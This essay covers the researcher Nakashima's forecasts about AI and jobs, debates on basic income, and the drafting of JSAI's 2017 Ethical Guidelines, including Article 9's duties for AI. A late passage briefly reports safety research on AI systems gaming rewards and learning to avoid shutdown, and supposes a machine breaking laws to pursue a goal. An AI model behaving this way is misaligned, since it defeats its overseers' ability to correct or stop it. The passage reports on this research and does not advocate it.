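Nakashima has said little about machines that control people. At Chukyo he brought up *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, films in which AI rules or destroys humanity, and asked whether AI that surpasses people would appear. In Shirai's account, he answered with the limits of AI at the time. He also said that people might exceed their biological limits through implants and nanotechnology.

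That is a weak answer to fears about control, because AI has since gained much of what he said it lacked, and he aimed to supply the rest through his own research programme. If those limits kept people safe, he was working to remove them, and there is no suggestion in his slides or Shirai's report of what would keep people safe afterwards.

Toru Nishigaki, a Japanese scholar of information, has a more principled objection to the singularity. According to Yamamoto's review of *AI Genron* (2018), Nishigaki examines what AI is and what it can and cannot do, as a basis for predicting the society it will bring. He draws on autopoiesis, Maturana and Varela's theory that living things continually produce themselves. People build machines for purposes that people choose, so in his view a machine has no autonomy and cannot take over from humanity. Nakashima cites the same theory but uses it as a guide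 to building better AI. Nishigaki's argument is only partly reassuring, because a machine can still do harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it.

Nakashima also wrote about AI for general readers. He and the computer scientist Hiroshi Maruyama edited *人工知能 その到達点と未来*, which an English-language bookseller lists as *Artificial Intelligence: Arrival & the Future* (2018). According to its library record, the book has an illustrated part that covers Society 5.0, a part on viewpoints and issues, and a short encyclopedia. Six other researchers contributed, including Hashida, Matsubara and Ikegami, so its forecasts are not all Nakashima's. Around the same time, he published *人工知能革命の真実* (The Truth about the AI Revolution) with the digital media researcher Dominick Chen.

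These books and lectures all predate ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, and contain no opinion on generative AI. Nakashima was still president of Sapporo City University in June 2024, when the university reported on its 2023 fiscal year. One of the city of Sapporo's goals for 2024 to 2030 is for the university's graduates to be able to use AI, but this is not a statement of Nakashima's views.

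### Who would pay people without jobs?

When Nakashima asked about rethinking capitalism, he may have been thinking of how income would be distributed if AI did the work, but he did not spell this out. Goods would still be produced, so a society could in principle support everyone. But most people now get their share through wages. Without wages, the income would go to whoever owned the machines, unless the state redistributed it. Neither Nakashima's 2016 slides nor Shirai's report mentions basic income, taxes or public ownership.

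Paying ¥70,000 a month to each of Japan's roughly 123 million people would cost about ¥103 trillion a year, before any savings on other benefits. By comparison, the national government's initial budget for fiscal 2025 was about ¥115 trillion.

Tomohiro Inoue, a macroeconomist at Komazawa University, also expects AI to take jobs, but he thinks the result could be a slump. In his 2016 book *人工知能と経済の未来* (AI and the Future of the Economy), he forecast general-purpose AI by about 2030. He defines this as AI that can do most of what an average worker does on a computer. In *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方* (Work in the Society of 2050), slides for the communications ministry, he argues that although AI could greatly increase output, people who lose their wages buy less. Demand then falls short of supply, prices drop and a deep slump may follow. He concludes that Japan needs a basic income, which would support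 demand as well as the people who receive it.

Many economists reply that earlier machines caused only local and temporary unemployment. In the journal *アド・スタディーズ* (Ad Studies), Inoue argued in 2025 that AI is different because it becomes more like a person as it advances, which the steam engine never did, however much engineers improved it. Workers displaced by steam could move to tasks that only people could do, but AI may become able to do those tasks too.

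A government might be unable to introduce a basic income even if it could afford one. Kazuhiko Fuji (2017), in *汎用AI時代を福音に変える「美意識革命」のすすめ* (Turning the Age of General AI into a Blessing through an "Aesthetic Revolution"), judged that doing so would be very hard in Japan because of the strong belief there that those who do not work should not eat. Fuji also cited John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that people would work three hours a day within a century. Keynes did not explain how to keep such a society stable, and Nakashima does not explain this in his forecast either.

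The mathematician Noriko Arai raises a different difficulty, which is that many people would struggle to do the work AI leaves over because they read poorly. She wrote about robots replacing white-collar workers in *人工知能の近未来* (The Near Future of AI), a 2015 collection from the research institute NIRA. In a 2018 book she argued that the singularity would not come but that AI would still take many jobs. She had tested the reading of Japanese schoolchildren and found that many could not understand their textbooks. Employers could therefore be short of skilled workers while many other people were unemployed.

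Nakashima did not reply to these critics in the slides or in the lecture that Shirai reported. His remark about schools comes closest to a reply. Teaching breadth and design would help with Arai's problem if it worked, but it would not help the people who still had no income.

### The evidence on jobs

Japan has not moved towards a society without jobs. In April 2016 the economy ministry estimated that Japan would have 7.35 million fewer jobs by fiscal 2030 if it did nothing to adapt to AI and robots. The estimated loss was 1.61 million if the country reformed regulation and education and its companies cooperated more. The number of people in work rose from about 65 million in 2016 to about 68 million in 2024, according to the government's labour force survey, as more women and older people took jobs. Unemployment stayed near 2.5% in 2025. Fiscal 2030 is still four years away, however. Japan's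 shrinking working-age population also makes it easier for employers to automate without dismissing anyone.

AI does not always free workers from drudgery either. The Japanese magazine *Works* reported in early 2024 that only 8% of people used AI heavily, and that people who were more satisfied with their jobs and careers used it more. In the same issue, an Amazon delivery driver said that the number of parcels doubled after an app was introduced, and that AI existed to make people overwork. This is one driver's account, but it shows how an employer can use the time software saves to demand more work.

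Telephone reception is a fairer test of Nakashima's list, because language models can now hold a conversation. In *Why Basic Income Is Essential in the AI Era*, Inoue (2021) wrote that information technology had already reduced the number of call-centre jobs in the United States. He wrote this before ChatGPT appeared, so the fall he described came from older technology.

Nakashima was right that AI could do some reception work, but people still do it too. Even the Hakodate trial of 2024–25, which ran on his company's software, needed a call centre for telephone bookings.

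## What part did Nakashima have in the JSAI Ethical Guidelines?

No known document shows that Nakashima helped write the JSAI Ethical Guidelines. The society's ethics committee wrote them under its chair, Yutaka Matsuo, a deep learning researcher at the University of Tokyo. The committee's slides of June 2016, *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* (What Is the JSAI Ethics Committee?), list nine members, and Nakashima is not one of them. Five were AI researchers: Matsuo, Toyoaki Nishida, Koichi Hori, Hideaki Takeda and Hiromitsu Hattori. The others were Arisa Ema, who studies science and technology in society, the novelist Satoshi Hase, the management consultant Makoto Shiono and the science writer Katsue Nagakura.

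### Nakashima's standing in the society

JSAI made Nakashima a fellow in 2008, one of three that year. JSAI's *Fellow* page spells his name "Nakajima", another reading of the same characters. JSAI's list of past presidents does not include him, but it does include three people close to him, Hori (2008–10), Matsubara (2014–16) and Noda (2020–22).

Nakashima has also sat on the society's board, but it is unclear whether he was still a member when the board approved the guidelines. If he was, he could have voted on the finished text, a much smaller part than drafting it.

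In 2015 the committee held its public discussion at Future University Hakodate, where Nakashima was president, because JSAI was holding its annual conference there. Papers for the society's general meeting, JSAI's *2016年定時社員総会(第31回)* (2016), list him among the conference's organizers. But Matsuo ran the ethics session, and Nakashima was not among its eight panelists. According to the following year's papers, JSAI's *2017年定時社員総会(第32回)* (2017), he was not on the 2016 panel either. He was also not on the May 2017 panel. The committee took comments from the audience and online as well, but there is no evidence that Nakashima sent one.

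Hori is the closest link between Nakashima and the guidelines, since he belonged to both the committee and AIUEO, Nakashima's student study group. They had therefore known each other for decades and may well have discussed the guidelines, but that is not evidence that Nakashima influenced them.

### How the committee wrote them

JSAI set up the committee in 2014. In JSAI's report of the May 2017 discussion, Matsuo recalled that the committee's members could not agree on what AI ethics was, or even what AI was. They decided to begin with the ethics of researchers.

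According to its slides, the committee also feared that someone outside the field would issue a thoughtless set of "three laws of AI" during the AI boom. The members did not want such rules to become a political or marketing tool, and thought that researchers needed to speak for themselves.

In September 2016 all nine members set out their shared views in the society's journal. Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues (2016), in *人工知能と倫理* (Artificial Intelligence and Ethics), argued that the people who build and use AI were a more immediate danger than AI itself. In one of their examples, Dallas police had killed a gunman that July with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. They also worried about programs that converse well enough to make people buy things, commit crimes or fall in love. A Japanese television documentary had shown a man in China who loved the chatbot Xiaoice and could not stop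 using it.

The committee presented its draft on 6 June 2016 at the annual conference in Kitakyushu. The philosopher Shun Tutiya (2016) responded in a talk called *「人工知能の倫理」?* ("The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence"?). He argued that AI researchers should not yet lecture anyone on the ethics of AI, because they had not settled what they themselves owed society and were only one of many groups that AI would affect. For both reasons, he said, a professional code was essential, since it would work like the Hippocratic oath and show that researchers were not a cult.

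Tutiya also criticized the draft because several articles overlapped and it mixed the duties of any citizen, such as obeying the law, with those of an expert, such as warning of dangers. He thought it needed a clause committing researchers to follow the code and make others follow it. He also raised "the machine question", whether machines can have duties or rights, and advised the committee not to promise what researchers could not do.

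The committee posted the draft online the next day and published its replies to the audience's comments on 30 June. Ethics specialists and the editors of the society's journal also commented. The committee finished a revised version in December, and JSAI announced the board's approval on 28 February 2017. The English version followed on 3 May.

### From code to guidelines

The draft was a "code of ethics for AI researchers" with ten articles. The final text has nine, and the committee changed the word "code" (綱領) to "guidelines" (指針). Most of the duties also became milder.

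| Subject | Draft, June 2016 | Final text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | All AI researchers and developers, who pledge to obey | JSAI members, who try to act accordingly |
| Threats to human safety | Must remove them | Try to remove them |
| Discrimination | None by race, nationality, religion, sex, occupation, disability or similar grounds | Take care not to discriminate when developing AI |
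| Personal data | No new use without consent | Handle it as the law requires |
| Unintended harm | Should repair or reduce it | No such duty |
| Misuse of AI | Must demand an explanation and stop unjustified misuse | Try to prevent it |
| The public | Enlighten people and correct their errors | Listen to people and learn from them |
| AI systems | Respect privacy | Must be able to follow the guidelines to become members of society |

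The narrower coverage is easy to defend because JSAI has no authority over researchers who are not members. In March 2017, it had 3,722 regular and 699 student members. Several of the weaker duties also fit Tutiya's advice about promises. For example, a researcher who finds a stranger misusing AI usually cannot make that person explain anything. Dropping the duty to repair unintended harm is harder to justify on those grounds, because the draft already allowed researchers to reduce harm they could not undo.

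The committee also removed a sentence from the draft that required researchers to take responsibility for their actions and the results if they judged that a law did not fit the technology. That could be read as permission to break the law in good conscience. Article 2 now requires members to respect laws, intellectual property and agreements, and forbids them to harm others or use AI with the intention of doing so.

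Some of the final text is still demanding. Under Article 7, members must examine the results of the AI they develop and warn society of potential dangers. They should also try to protect whistleblowers from suffering for reporting misuse. Article 6 rules out false or unclear claims and calls for a scientific account of a system's limits. Article 5, which had no counterpart in the draft, is devoted to safety and control. Members must keep both in mind and give users suitable information and warnings.

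### Article 9: duties for AI

Under the last article, AI must be able to follow the guidelines as JSAI members do if it is to become a member of society, or something close to one. In the Japanese version, this ability is a condition of entry. The English version, in which AI "must abide by" the guidelines, reads more like an order to machines.

The committee had been considering the legal position of AI for some time. In the 2016 article, Matsuo and colleagues wrote that once a self-driving car makes all the driving decisions, responsibility for an accident may pass from the driver to the manufacturer, and insurance has to change too. This led the members to wonder whether the law might eventually recognize an "artificial person" (人工人) alongside human beings and companies. Such persons might compete on safety, as companies compete for profit.

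Matsuo (2017) gave the committee's reasons for Article 9 in a statement on the day of the announcement. The guidelines were meant to be "reflexive", applying to what researchers make by following them, and he compared this with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. He thought the Japanese public could easily imagine AI as a member of society because they had grown up with the cartoon robots Astro Boy and Doraemon. Above all, he wanted people to discuss what membership of society means and what it would take for AI to comply. At the May discussion, he added that the necessary technology did not exist yet.

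One objection is that a machine cannot answer for what it does. It has no money to pay damages and no reputation it cares about, so giving it duties may let its makers avoid blame. The guidelines partly address this, because Article 9 does not release the members who build a system from Articles 1 to 8. The "artificial person" would still need something more, such as compulsory insurance, before a victim could get compensation from it.

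A second difficulty is that the committee wrote the other articles for people. Article 8 requires members to keep improving their own abilities. For a researcher that means further study, but for an AI it could mean the self-improvement that worries people who fear the singularity. Article 1 requires members to try to remove threats to human safety, and a powerful machine might do so by violating privacy or breaking the law. Unlike Asimov, who ranked his laws of robotics, JSAI did not specify which article takes priority when two conflict.

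Article 9 is therefore a poor specification for a machine, though it is still useful for starting the discussion Matsuo wanted. That discussion has since become practical for developers such as the American company Anthropic, which trains its Claude models on written principles it calls a constitution and has to decide which human duties to include and what to do when they conflict.

### Guidelines without penalties

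JSAI has no procedure for enforcing the guidelines. Matsuo wrote in the same statement that the committee had no pressing plan to check whether submitted papers or research projects complied. JSAI can expel members, and expulsions were on the agenda of its general meetings in 2016 and 2017, but the guidelines set no penalty for a breach. The committee also did not add the compliance clause that Tutiya had asked for.

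Matsuo answered that the guidelines were a first step towards a conversation with the public. He said they stated the obvious: that AI researchers work for society's benefit and are not "mad scientists". The committee would consider a practical procedure if most members and most of the public wanted one.

This is reasonable for a society that had just begun to discuss the subject. But researchers who already meant well had little reason to change what they did, and the others faced no penalty. A modest procedure, such as asking researchers to describe how their work could be misused, would have given Article 7 some effect without requiring JSAI to judge anyone's intentions.

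At the May 2017 discussion, Ema compared the guidelines with two recent documents from abroad. The engineers' association IEEE had published 138 pages on eight topics, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had issued 23 principles. She classed JSAI's text as mainly research ethics, except for Article 9, whereas the other two also covered the governance and social effects of AI.

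### How Nakashima's views compare

Nakashima is not known to have commented on the guidelines, so this comparison is not evidence that he agreed with or shaped them. He spoke at Chukyo University eleven days before JSAI announced the board's approval. Shirai's report of the lecture mentions neither ethics nor the guidelines, but it may be incomplete.

Nakashima expected AI to amplify human intelligence while people did the creative work. Hori started from a similar position. According to his biography in the committee's 2016 article, he had studied AI as a tool to help people work more creatively, and became interested in ethics because AI seemed unlikely to remain a mere tool. Article 9 is based on the same doubt. Nakashima's idea of AI as an amplifier gives less reason for that doubt, since an amplifier does not need to be a member of society.

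Nakashima and the committee held similar views on the danger from AI itself. He answered the fear that machines would surpass people by pointing to what AI could not do. Most of the committee's experts also dismissed the danger, and Matsuo and colleagues wrote that nobody had a workable way to build AI that improves itself. But they acknowledged that experts had misjudged technology before, and they took some technical work on safety seriously. They described research at Google on systems that cause harm because a designer gave them the wrong goal, or that find an easy but unwanted way to earn a reward. They also cited work on training a system so that it does not learn to avoid being switched off.

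On the economy, the committee went further than Nakashima's question about rethinking capitalism. Matsuo and colleagues imagined software that could recognize how hard each person worked, so that a state could distribute wealth according to effort. They suggested that this might solve the free-rider problem in socialist countries. They admitted that the idea might be too optimistic, and they did not discuss how such monitoring would affect the privacy that their own draft protected.

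Article 7 requires members to examine the results of their AI, and Article 9 would extend that duty to AI. But Nakashima holds, in his work on the frame problem, that nobody can work out every effect of an action. If he is right, nobody can comply completely. The committee did not address this difficulty, and the guidelines do not help a member or a machine choose which effects to check.

### Since 2017

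The guidelines allow for revision. The committee meets when necessary, and the board approves any change. JSAI lists no revision among its headlines for the committee from August 2021 to June 2026. Its site also has a Korean translation of the guidelines from 2017.

The committee has continued the discussion in other ways. It held a session on AI, creativity and copyright in 2022, and published the society's message on large generative models in April 2023. It also gives awards for work on the ethical, legal and social issues of AI, and announced the results of the third round in May 2026. In Hokkaido University's *JSAI Board of Directors* (2021), a researcher at the university announced that he had been elected to JSAI's board as director of ethics and would work with the committee.

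The question behind Article 9 came up again at the 2025 annual conference. According to Hokkaido University's *JSAI 2025* (2025), the ethics board helped organize a session on how society might reach a consensus about agency and morality when people and AI work together. In June 2026 the committee posted proposals for JSAI's fortieth anniversary.
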